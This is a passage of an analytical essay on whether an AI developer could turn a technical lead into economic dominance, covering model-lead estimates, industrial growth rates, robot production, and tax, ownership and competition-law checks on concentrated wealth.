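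Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a better idea of how quickly AI reaches everyone else. Epoch AI found that the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put the gap at three months. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by finding the latest date when the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. This test is lenient toward open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

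The lead over open models may be longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results from autumn 2026, with gaps of 6–7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

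These gaps are more likely to overstate than understate a would-be monopolist's lead, because the leader's nearest competitor is usually another developer of closed models, not the developer of the best open one.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these figures compare released models. A developer may keep its best system for its own use, so its real lead could be longer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the trend in benchmark scores was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. But other developers have unreleased models too, so the gap between developers may have been no larger than it looked.

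A lead in AI research is even harder to measure, because it depends on how much more the leader's researchers gain from AI than its rivals' researchers do. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that a survey on how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, among other things, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

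The usual measurements are also backward-looking: they count the time since the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If a follower is four months behind and improves half as fast as the leader did, it will need eight months to reach that level, and the leader will have improved further by then.

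The table shows how fast physical capital would have to double to overtake the rest of the world within leads of different lengths.

| Length of the lead | What it corresponds to | Longest doubling time that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median model's time at the top of Epoch AI's index | About 6 days |
| 4 months | Average lag of open-weight models, early 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| 7 months | Average lag of Chinese models since 2023 | About 3½ weeks |
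| 14 months | Longest lag of Chinese models since 2023 | About 7 weeks |
| 3 years | Hypothetical | About 4 months |

If the company started with $250 billion, as in Davidson's revised scenario, it would need 10.6 doublings, and each of these times would be about a fifth shorter.

### How fast an automated economy could double

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used American industrial statistics to calculate a doubling time close to Davidson's estimate of one year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts with government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list the electricity, ore and machining a smelter needs. Binder then replaces the human workers in the calculation with robots and computer chips, which the economy can manufacture like any other equipment.

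The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests its output. Using this method, Binder estimates that it could double about every year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change the result.

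This calculation assumes that AI can do all the work people do, but not any new technology. Binder considers it conservative because American factories in 2017 used methods designed for human workers and human wages. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he lets producers change their methods, for instance by using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. His central estimate is then a growth rate g of 1 to 2 per year. Since the doubling time is 0.69/g, capital would double every four to eight months.

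Other changes would slow growth. An economy that reinvested only half its output would take 20 months to double. One that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants currently cost more to produce. Binder is less worried about jobs that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it required more workers. That is 4.3 doublings, only half of what Davidson's company needs, although the company could also hire workers away from other firms.

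A fully automated economy would also take time to build. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first.

At first, one company could grow faster than the whole economy by buying equipment from others. Going from $1 trillion of capital to $2 trillion would take $1 trillion of new equipment, less than 1% of a year's world GDP. But going from $200 trillion to $400 trillion would take almost two years of today's world GDP. By then the company could no longer rely on other people's factories, and its growth would depend on how fast its own factories could build more factories.

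*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation begins after AI has learned to do everything. There is little sign of such an explosion so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks 12 indicators of an economic transformation and had found no decisive evidence of one as of July 2026.

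### How fast robots and factories are growing now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly people can expand robot production before robots do much of the work themselves. It estimates current growth for five kinds of robot, then considers the effect of a sudden rise in demand. In earlier emergencies, the annual growth factor rose to about 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous level. American fighter plane production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it.

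| Type of robot | Produced in 2025 | Recent doubling time of annual production | Doubling time after a surge in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months | No separate estimate |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months | 5–8 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3½ years | 10–16 months |
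| Drones | About 16 million | About 2¾ years | 10–16 months |

Robot arms are the best guide to industry, because factories have used them for decades. Production of humanoids is growing much faster, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. All these figures are for robots produced each year, not robots in use. If a factory makes 100 robots a year and each lasts ten years, the number in use will level off at 1,000, because new robots will then only replace old ones.

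The time needed to build factories also delays new production. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one takes at least six to nine months in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

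Some parts would also run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducer production can grow fairly quickly because the parts need only micrometre precision. Chip production is probably harder to expand because it requires nanometre precision and clean rooms.

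Denain and Rivière think producing 5–10 million humanoid robots a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. At $30,000 each, a price Binder uses as an illustration, even 10 million would be worth $300 billion, less than 0.1% of the world's physical capital. The robots could build things worth far more than they cost, but that would take more time.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Better AI could design factories faster and waste less time on site, but it would do less to shorten delays that other people control. For example, an AI could write a permit application in minutes, but officials would still decide when to approve it, and the grid operator would still decide when to connect the factory.

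### What each lead would allow

At Binder's basic rate of one doubling a year, the company's $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.26 trillion during a four-month lead. A three-year lead would take it to $8 trillion, or 2% of what everyone else owns. If the company's capital doubled every four months, at the fast end of his later estimate, three years would be just enough to match everyone else's wealth, assuming theirs didn't grow. If everyone else's capital doubled once a year with older technology, the company would need about 4.3 years.

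A four-month lead is too short even to finish a factory at today's best speed. Suppose each dollar of working capital can produce *a* dollars of new capital a year, but new capital takes T years to build before it produces anything. To double every d years, the company needs

a = (0.69/d) × 2^(T/d).

The second factor accounts for the fact that a factory opening today uses materials and machines from T years ago, when the company was smaller. If construction takes six months, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1 a year for the total to double annually, and about $6 a year for it to double every four months. Doubling every two weeks would require about $150,000 a year from each dollar, because the company would have to double 13 times while each factory was under construction.

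The company would therefore need machines that skip most of this construction, like the microscopic self-replicating ones that Kokotajlo considered possible. Davidson writes in his Forethought essay that infrastructure might double in "mere weeks" at the limits of technology. But a company with a lead of a few months would have to reach those limits first and then have time for nearly nine doublings.

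A lead of several years would make the scenario much more realistic, because ordinary factories would have time to multiply. No AI developer has had a lead that long since 2023.

### Whether automated research could extend a lead

The main reason to expect longer leads is that AI may start to improve itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, such progress could sustain itself without more chips if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Each improvement would then provide enough extra AI researchers to produce the next one. Past data suggest that the gain might be smaller than this, though there is a good chance it is large enough.

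If quality doubles r times for each doubling of research effort, and r is below 1, an initial doubling leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) doublings. At r = 0.7, that is 3.3 doublings, or about a tenfold increase in effective research effort, before progress fades. When r is 1 or more, progress continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times.

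Faster progress would make the leader more capable but wouldn't necessarily keep it ahead for longer. Suppose a second developer automates its research six months after the first. By then the first may have much better AI, but if the second develops at the same pace, it will reach that level six months later. To extend its lead to several years, the first would have to use its AI to slow the second down or to get hold of the chips it needs. Even a short lead would still help it design better machines in the meantime.

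### Chips, copying and secrecy

Computing power could help a leader stay ahead. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). The paper argues that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference with clever ideas or copying. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments, so those with more of it can also test more ideas.

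The company with the best model doesn't necessarily own the most chips, though. Google controls more AI computing power than any other company, largely because it designs its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, which also develops competing models. If Anthropic wanted to buy most of the world's AI chips, it would have to persuade this competitor to sell. Google already has its own chips but would still have to acquire more from other owners.

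Competitors can also learn a lot from a leader's successes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power for training. Ho points out that even a competitor who knew exactly what to do might need about three months to train the new model, and the leader could use that time to improve its own.

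Training on a leader's outputs may be the most effective kind of copying. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho guesses that such copying could reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

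Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. This can help leaders as well as followers, since the richest developers can hire the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Ho mostly compares rich developers with poor ones. A monopolist would also have to stay ahead of other rich developers, who can copy its ideas and have the chips to use them. That makes a lead of several years unlikely unless the leader can keep its methods secret or governments restrict its competitors.

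A leader can keep its best model to itself, as Kokotajlo's company does, and withhold information about its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Globaia, METR acknowledged that this left the public relying on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. If one developer gained a lead of years, outsiders might not find out until it had started building an industrial base.

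## Taxes, limits on holdings and wider ownership

Even if no AI developer keeps a lead long enough to build an industrial base, an owner who earns higher returns than everyone else could still gain a growing share of wealth over decades. Economists discuss taxes more than any other check on this slower route to control. Many of the proposed taxes would give people an income from automated production but leave the same owner in control of it, so people might be kept out of poverty and still depend on that owner.

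### How high a capital tax would have to be

Take again the owner who reinvests a return of 25% a year while everyone else reinvests 15%. After a year, she has $1.25 for each dollar she started with, and the others have $1.15. To hold her share of all wealth constant, a tax must take 10 cents of her $1.25, or 8% of her year-end wealth. In general, the rate is

t = 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r),

where r is her return and g is the growth rate of everyone else's wealth.

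| Growth of the owner's wealth before tax | Growth of everyone else's wealth | Annual tax that holds her share constant |
|---|---|---|
| 16% a year | 15% a year | 0.9% |
| 25% a year | 15% a year | 8% |
| Doubles every year | 15% a year | 43% |
| Doubles every four months | 15% a year | 86% |

The rate has to be higher for her than for other people, because if everyone paid 8% and the government spent the money, her wealth would still grow faster than theirs. A lower rate would be enough if the government gave other people the tax she paid and they invested it, because their wealth would then grow faster. Once she owned half of everything, the rate needed would be 4%.

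An 8% tax on her wealth takes 40% of her annual return, which is far more than such owners pay now. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that the American government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income from AI going to the richest fifth of households. It also cites an estimate that California's billionaires paid 0.2% of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. A proposed Californian tax would take 5% of billionaires' wealth over five years, or about 1% a year.

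An annual tax is much better suited to limiting a slow concentration of wealth than a rapid one. A company whose capital doubled every month would double it 12 times before the first tax bill arrived, and could keep doubling it while disputing the amount.

The tax can weaken an owner's control even if it only holds her share of wealth constant. If she pays by selling 8% of her company shares every year, her stake halves in a little over eight years. But a founder with special voting shares, like Elon Musk at SpaceX, could sell ordinary shares and keep control.

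### Why a consumption tax would leave the owner in place

Many economists would rather tax what people spend. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to become the main source of government revenue as AI replaces workers and taxes on wages bring in less. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Trammell and Patel agree that in a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would be efficient.

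However, the tax would hardly affect an owner who saves nearly everything. If she has $1 trillion and spends $1 billion a year on herself, a 100% consumption tax would cost her another $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of her fortune. The tax would double the price of a yacht but would not apply to a power station, which is an investment. She could therefore keep converting digital wealth into real assets without paying it.

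For this reason, Trammell and Patel want a tax that, over time, takes a larger share of wealth from richer people. A progressive consumption tax could in principle do this, since people invest in order to spend eventually. But a rich owner could put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate, and she would control the capital in the meantime.

Korinek and Lockwood also expect consumption taxes to fail at a later stage, when AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest most of what the economy produces. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, uses some of the output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. People live entirely on a tax on that capital. A higher rate gives them more today but leaves less capital to tax later.

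In the simplest version, the best annual rate is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%, however productive the AI is. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate depends on productivity and is about 11% when capital yields 20% a year.

Neither rate would end the AI entity's dominance. If its capital would otherwise grow by 25% a year, it would still grow by 20% after a 4% tax. People's income would grow just as fast, but they would own none of the machines that produced it and would have to trust the AI entity to keep paying.

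In a note on Korinek and Lockwood's paper, the Brookings Institution discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. It adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

### The cost in growth and wages

Taxing capital would probably slow growth more in an automated economy than it does now. Growth in rich countries comes mainly from technology that saves labour, so a lower saving rate makes the economy smaller without permanently slowing its growth. But if machines can build more machines without workers, growth depends directly on how much output people reinvest.

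Suppose capital yields 20% a year and its owners reinvest everything, so the economy grows by 20% a year. If a tax takes a quarter of that return and the people who receive the money spend it, growth falls to 15%. After 30 years, the economy is only about 28% as large as it would have been without the tax. Trammell and Patel think a capital tax would be worth this kind of loss if people want to limit inequality. They add that high taxes would at least no longer discourage work, because production would not depend on it.

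They call a global and highly progressive capital tax "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies in Economic Forces that workers could end up paying for such a tax as long as the economy still needs them. In his model, people save only if they earn a certain return after tax, such as 3% a year. If the government takes 40% of the return, machines have to earn 5% before tax. People invest less until machines are scarce enough to earn that much, and wages fall because each worker has less equipment.

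The size of the fall depends on how much of national income goes to capital. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and machines never wear out, wages fall by about 22% when capital receives a third of income and by 64% when it receives two thirds. The tax would therefore do more damage as automation advanced, until wages no longer mattered. Albrecht points out that even a perfect international agreement would not solve this problem, because it would stop people from moving their capital abroad but not from saving less. Governments could still tax consumption or land.

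His argument is stronger against a tax on all capital than against one on the largest fortunes. If only people with more than $100 billion paid the tax, everyone else would still be willing to save for a 3% return. They could build the factories that the largest owners no longer wanted to build, and wages might hardly fall. But if the largest owners earned more because they were better at investing, moving capital away from them would reduce total output. Trammell and Patel think large investors may have such an advantage.

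*dos capital* argues that some of this dispute is about goals. A tax can reduce inequality even if it makes the economy smaller, while Albrecht is mostly concerned with how much workers earn. If AI made the world extremely rich, a very small tax would support everyone comfortably. An owner might willingly pay it in exchange for keeping control of the power stations.

### How capital could leave

A single country that taxed capital heavily might lose much of it. Investors can move their capital abroad without shipping factories, by letting old machines wear out and building the new ones somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in the other country, she has twice as much there after around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

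Automation would also give owners more choice about where to put their factories. Factories now need workers with suitable skills, but robot factories could operate in countries with very few people. They might eventually operate in international waters or in space, where no government collects taxes.

Large countries can sometimes force small ones to cooperate. In 2010, the United States threatened to take 30% of all American payments to any foreign bank that did not report its American customers, and Switzerland gave up its tradition of bank secrecy. This worked partly because tax havens have small economies and need access to large ones. If growth depended on capital instead of people, a haven might not stay small. Suppose a haven starts with 5% of the world's capital, and its capital grows by 25% a year while capital elsewhere grows by 15%. After about 35 years, it would have as much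 capital as the rest of the world.

Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to monitor international agreements and punish countries that break them. *Dos capital* is more confident that major powers could impose a worldwide tax if they wanted to, using capital controls and pressure on weaker countries, but it doubts that their governments would still answer to voters. An owner's physical assets would also tie her to particular places for a while. She could move to another country in a day, but the government could seize the data centres and power stations she left behind if she didn't pay the tax.

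### Inheritance taxes and spending rules

Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances especially heavily and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. They expect this to reduce saving by less than other capital taxes would, because people tend to care more about their own future spending than about their heirs'. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

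An inheritance tax would help break up family fortunes, but it comes too rarely to replace an annual tax. If a fortune passes to an heir every 30 years, a tax at death would have to take about 92% to have the same effect as 8% a year. An owner could earn 25% a year for decades before the tax was due. She could also put her assets in a trust or a company, which would continue after her death. *Dos capital* objects that owners might not die in a world with such advanced AI.

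Another proposal is to require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. A foundation that earns a 5% return and spends the required 5% of its year-end assets stays about the same size. With a 25% return, its assets still grow by nearly 19% a year (1.25 × 0.95 ≈ 1.19) and double about every four years. The minimum would have to be 8% to keep its assets from growing faster than the wealth of people who earn 15%, the same as the tax rate that holds a private owner's share constant, and 20% to stop them from growing at all.

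For individuals, Trammell and Patel describe the rule as a 100% tax on saving above some level, if the government confiscates whatever people were required to spend but didn't. It might be easier to pass than a wealth tax because politicians would not have to call it one. But it would be hard to define what counts as spending. An owner could fund research that makes her companies more valuable, or pay a company she controls for services she doesn't need. *Dos capital* predicts enormous waste, since people would have to use up resources just to satisfy the rule.

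### Land, resources and monopoly profits

Taxes on land and minerals avoid two problems with capital taxes, because owners cannot move land abroad and will not produce less of it. But the tax on a piece of land cannot exceed what the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. If natural resources receive about 5% of the world's $110 trillion income, taxing away all of that share would raise at most $5.5 trillion a year, or nearly $700 per person. City land would add to this, since much of its value comes from being near other people. Taxing only the land also means separating the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, which can be hard.

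An owner of robots and factories could pay a heavy land tax and still get richer faster than everyone else. The tax would matter more if land later became the main limit on production.

Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to other things that nobody can produce more of, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and unique datasets. They also include monopoly profits, meaning returns above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. In principle, governments could take nearly all of these profits without discouraging investment. That makes the tax attractive against a company with a monopoly on advanced AI, like the one in Davidson's scenario. But a high return may also be the reward for a risky investment, and taxing it away would discourage future risky investments.

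One way to tax only excess profits is to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. At a tax rate of 50%, a company that spends $10 billion on a factory saves $5 billion in tax. If the factory later brings in $12 billion, the company pays half in tax and keeps $6 billion. It has put in $5 billion of its own money, so it earns 20%, the same return as without the tax. In effect, the government pays half the costs and gets half the proceeds.

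This design is seriously flawed as a check on one owner, because a company that spends all of its $100 billion in revenue on new factories owes nothing that year. The government would collect money only once the company slowed its investment, and by then the company might own most of the factories.

Taxes on computing power, robots or AI services raise a similar question about what to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would at first tax only AI services that people consume, such as a home-cleaning robot's work, and leave business use untaxed. They think taxes on computers and robots owned by AI systems would matter more later, when those systems reinvest most of their income. A tax on tokens would be a poor long-term choice if Growiec and colleagues are right that AI software's share of income will fall towards zero.

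### Spreading the ownership of capital

Governments could instead try to raise other people's returns. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings deposits more freely, perhaps with stronger deposit insurance, so that small savers could share in investments now open only to large ones. Governments could also make it easier for companies to sell shares to the public, or tax private companies more heavily. If these measures cut the owner's advantage in returns from ten percentage points to one, she would take centuries longer to reach half of all wealth.

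The policy would expose small savers to more risk and require taxpayers to rescue banks whose investments failed. It would also do little against a company that financed its growth from its own monopoly profits and never sold shares, and it would not help people with nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022.

Growiec and his co-authors therefore favour giving people capital directly, or taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income. Their September 2026 paper compares policies using their model of an economy in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital. Income inequality then depends almost entirely on how unequally capital is owned and how much of the income from it the government redistributes.

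If the government taxes capital income at a rate τ and pays the revenue out equally, the variance of people's incomes relative to the average falls to (1 − τ)² times its previous level. A 50% tax would reduce it to a quarter. But in the model, each person still owns the same capital as before. The table gives the paper's results for a fully automated economy.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
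|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Capital or computing tax, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits for computers and robots, with the revenue paid out | Unchanged | Lower |
| Energy or land tax, paid out | Unchanged | Somewhat lower, less certain |
| Consumption tax, paid out | Unchanged | Somewhat lower, less certain |
| Tax on AI software or tokens, paid out | Unchanged | Unchanged |

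Universal basic capital gives each person a right to part of the income from capital, and it is the only policy in the table that changes who owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights. Otherwise, someone who needed rent money could sell their rights to the dominant owner, and ownership would concentrate again.

The paper ranks policies but cannot estimate how large their effects would be. It also assumes that without new policies, each kind of capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now. In Trammell and Patel's account, differences in saving and returns would keep increasing that inequality, so a single transfer of capital might not be enough.

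### Public funds and stakes in AI companies

A public fund could hold shares for everyone, which Dynan and colleagues see as having several advantages over a tax. A new government can cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to give away shares that the public already owned. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxes so they can pay shareholders more, and the public would benefit from this as a shareholder. But the fund would receive money only if the company paid dividends or the fund could sell its shares, and a founder who controls the board could reinvest all the profits for decades.

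The American proposals of 2026 range from the 5% stakes that OpenAI reportedly suggested to the 50% stakes in Senator Sanders's bill. At their November 2026 valuations, 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $440 per American, and half about $4,400. If the companies became a hundred times as valuable, those amounts would rise to $44,000 and $440,000. Korinek and Lockwood regard shares as a kind of insurance because shares pay out most if AI transforms the economy.

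Academic proposals differ in how the fund would get its shares. Dynan and colleagues describe one by Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025), in which companies that develop generative AI pay a one-time tax in their own shares. The government would have to decide what counts as an AI company, which is difficult when retailers and carmakers also build AI systems. Garman would avoid this problem by requiring contributions from large firms in general. According to Growiec and colleagues, he also suggests basing contributions on domestic sales, so that a firm could not reduce its contribution by moving its headquarters abroad.

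If the government borrows to buy shares, it is betting that they will earn more than the interest on its debt. Buying only listed shares would be simpler, but much of the gain from AI might come before companies go public. A fund that invested earlier would have to choose among start-ups, and the press would report some of its losses.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases now, or passing a law that triggers purchases once capital's share of national income exceeds a set level. This would help if concentration took decades. But official statistics are published with a delay, and a company whose capital doubled every few months might be dominant before the law triggered any purchases.

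Whether a fund should vote its shares is another hard choice. Politicians may use a voting fund to reward friends or protect favoured companies, but a fund that never votes can strengthen a company's founder. If she owns 20% of the company and such a fund buys half of the company's shares from small investors, her 20% becomes 40% of the votes that count.

The government could avoid holding so much power itself by putting the shares in individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes: untradable claims on a public fund, and index fund shares that people can sell at any time. The first option protects people from selling too early but leaves investment decisions to the government. The second gives them real control, but they could lose everything.

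An American fund would also leave out people in other countries. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to them whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the income from the machines in their country. A steelworks in Poland that depended on an American company's robots would gain nothing from that company's payments to Americans.

AI companies could also promise to share exceptional profits through a Windfall Clause, which Korinek and Lockwood describe as a voluntary commitment. A company might agree to one early because it costs nothing unless the profits arrive. How much the clause would share depends heavily on its threshold. Suppose a company promises half of its annual profits above 1% of world GDP, or $1.1 trillion. No company today has even revenue that high, so the promise would take effect only once the company was larger than any in history.

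The company could also delay payment by spending more on research, which would lower its reported profits. By the time it owed a large sum, the government might depend on it too much to enforce the promise. Even if the company paid in full, the clause would not change who held the votes in it.

### The case against hard limits

A ceiling on personal wealth would be the most direct way to stop one person from building the kind of fortune that Trammell and Patel describe, however high her returns were. If the limit were $100 billion, the government would take everything above it or require the owner to sell or give it away, which is in effect a 100% tax above the limit.

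The first drawback of a limit on holdings is lost investment. An owner at the limit has no financial reason to make another good investment, so she may spend more, leave the country or stop trying. Other people can take over her investments, but they may not manage them as well. *Dos capital* argues that under a wealth tax in an automated economy, robots might work just as hard for new owners, but those owners would direct them towards different goals.

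Valuing the assets would also be difficult. On Anthropic's first day of trading, a founder with 5% would have had $75 billion at the offer price, just over $100 billion around noon and $87.5 billion at the close. Under a $100 billion ceiling, she would have been over the limit around noon and back under it by the close. The government could use an average price over a year instead. Private companies are harder to value because nobody trades their shares regularly. A founder might owe billions on a stake she couldn't sell, in a company that might turn out to be worth nothing.

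*Dos capital* expects wealth taxes to drive start-ups away for this reason. It predicts that California's proposed tax would destroy San Francisco's position as the centre of the technology industry, even if founders could pay in shares. It acknowledges that the industry has often made empty threats to leave, but argues that wealth taxes are different from high income taxes, which most rich people complain about but pay.

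Selling shares in a large listed company would be easier. A founder with a $400 billion stake would owe $32 billion under an 8% tax. If $10 billion of the shares traded every day and she sold no more than a tenth of that, she would need 32 trading days. Her sales would lower the price by less than 4%, according to the square-root law of market impact. A new $100 billion ceiling on holdings would be far more disruptive, because she would have to sell $300 billion of shares, which would take more than a year at the same pace.

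A personal ceiling also wouldn't limit the size or power of a company with many shareholders. Davidson's company could outgrow the rest of the world even if nobody owned more than 1% of it, and its chief executive would still decide who got electricity. Limiting a company's market share is a task for competition law. People could also get around the ceiling by dividing a fortune among relatives or moving it to a foundation whose board they chose.

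Some proposals limit the total quantity of machines instead. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Kokotajlo and others in which countries agree to cap their production of robots and computing power. Companies would buy permits at auction and could trade them freely, and everyone would receive a dividend from the revenue. Because a company must buy the permit before it builds anything, the payment is harder to avoid than a tax on existing machines. But the richest company could outbid the others and buy most of the permits, so the plan would also need a limit on how many each company could hold.

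Any hard limit raises the question of where the excess goes. If the government kept everything above the limit, it could become the dominant owner, and it would also have an army and a police force. Trammell and Patel note that state ownership need not mean central planning, because the state could own all the AI-run businesses, let them compete, and pay citizens an income. Citizens would still depend on a single owner for that income, and they could replace the people in charge of the state only as long as elections worked.

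## Competition law, ownership rules and oversight of AI-run firms

A cap on one person's fortune would not limit the company she runs, but other laws already limit what companies can buy. Competition authorities can stop a company from taking over a rival, and in a few industries the law limits how much one owner may hold. Most of these rules apply when an asset changes hands. An owner who buys power stations may therefore have to comply with them, whether she pays in cash, shares or borrowed money, but she may never have to if she builds the stations instead.

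| Rule | Buying existing assets | Building new ones | Exchanging an agent-market balance for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Yes, if the purchase would reduce competition | Usually not | No |
| Monopolisation law | Only as part of an unfair campaign against rivals | Only as part of an unfair campaign against rivals | No |
| Cap on acquisitions, as in American banking | Yes, above the cap | No | No |
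| Foreign-investment review | Yes, if the buyer is foreign | Rarely | No |
| Licences with an ownership limit, as in American television | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controls on agent markets | No | No | Yes |

### Merger review

In the United States, the Clayton Act bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Companies must notify the government before most deals worth more than about $130 million and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. If officials object, they have to persuade a court to stop the deal. In the EU, the European Commission reviews deals between companies whose revenues exceed certain thresholds and can block them without going to court first.

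American officials measure how concentrated a market is by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If a company with 20% of a market buys one with 15%, this index rises by 2 × 20 × 15 = 600. Under the government's 2023 merger guidelines, officials presume that a deal is harmful if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the index would rise by more than 100. If the first company instead builds enough factories to reach 35%, the market may become just as concentrated, but merger officials don't have to approve the expansion.

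The same arithmetic shows how an owner could acquire much of the economy by buying a little of each industry. An AI company that makes no electricity, transformers or robots has a 0% share of each market, so its first purchase in each one does not raise the index. Officials could still object if, for example, the company might stop selling transformers to rivals' data centres. But they examine the markets a deal affects, not the total share of a country's physical capital the buyer would own. American rules also exempt many purchases from notification, including new equipment bought in the ordinary course of business, newly built facilities that have never earned income, and farmland.

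Companies can sometimes get what they want from a merger without buying the other company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The European Commission considered this equivalent to a merger, but Inflection's revenue was too small to meet the EU thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in another case, that the Commission could not review deals that national authorities had no power to review themselves. This method works well for acquiring skills and software, but it doesn't give the buyer physical assets such as a steelworks.

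### Monopolisation law

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. Under the Sherman Act, the government has to show that a company gained or kept its monopoly by improper means, which the Supreme Court in 1966 distinguished from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A company that overtook everyone because its robots built better factories would therefore have a strong defence. EU law also allows a company to be dominant and bans only the abuse of that position. American courts generally let a monopolist set its own prices, but EU law counts unfair prices as abuse, so the Commission could in principle act against a dominant company that overcharged a steelworks for electricity.

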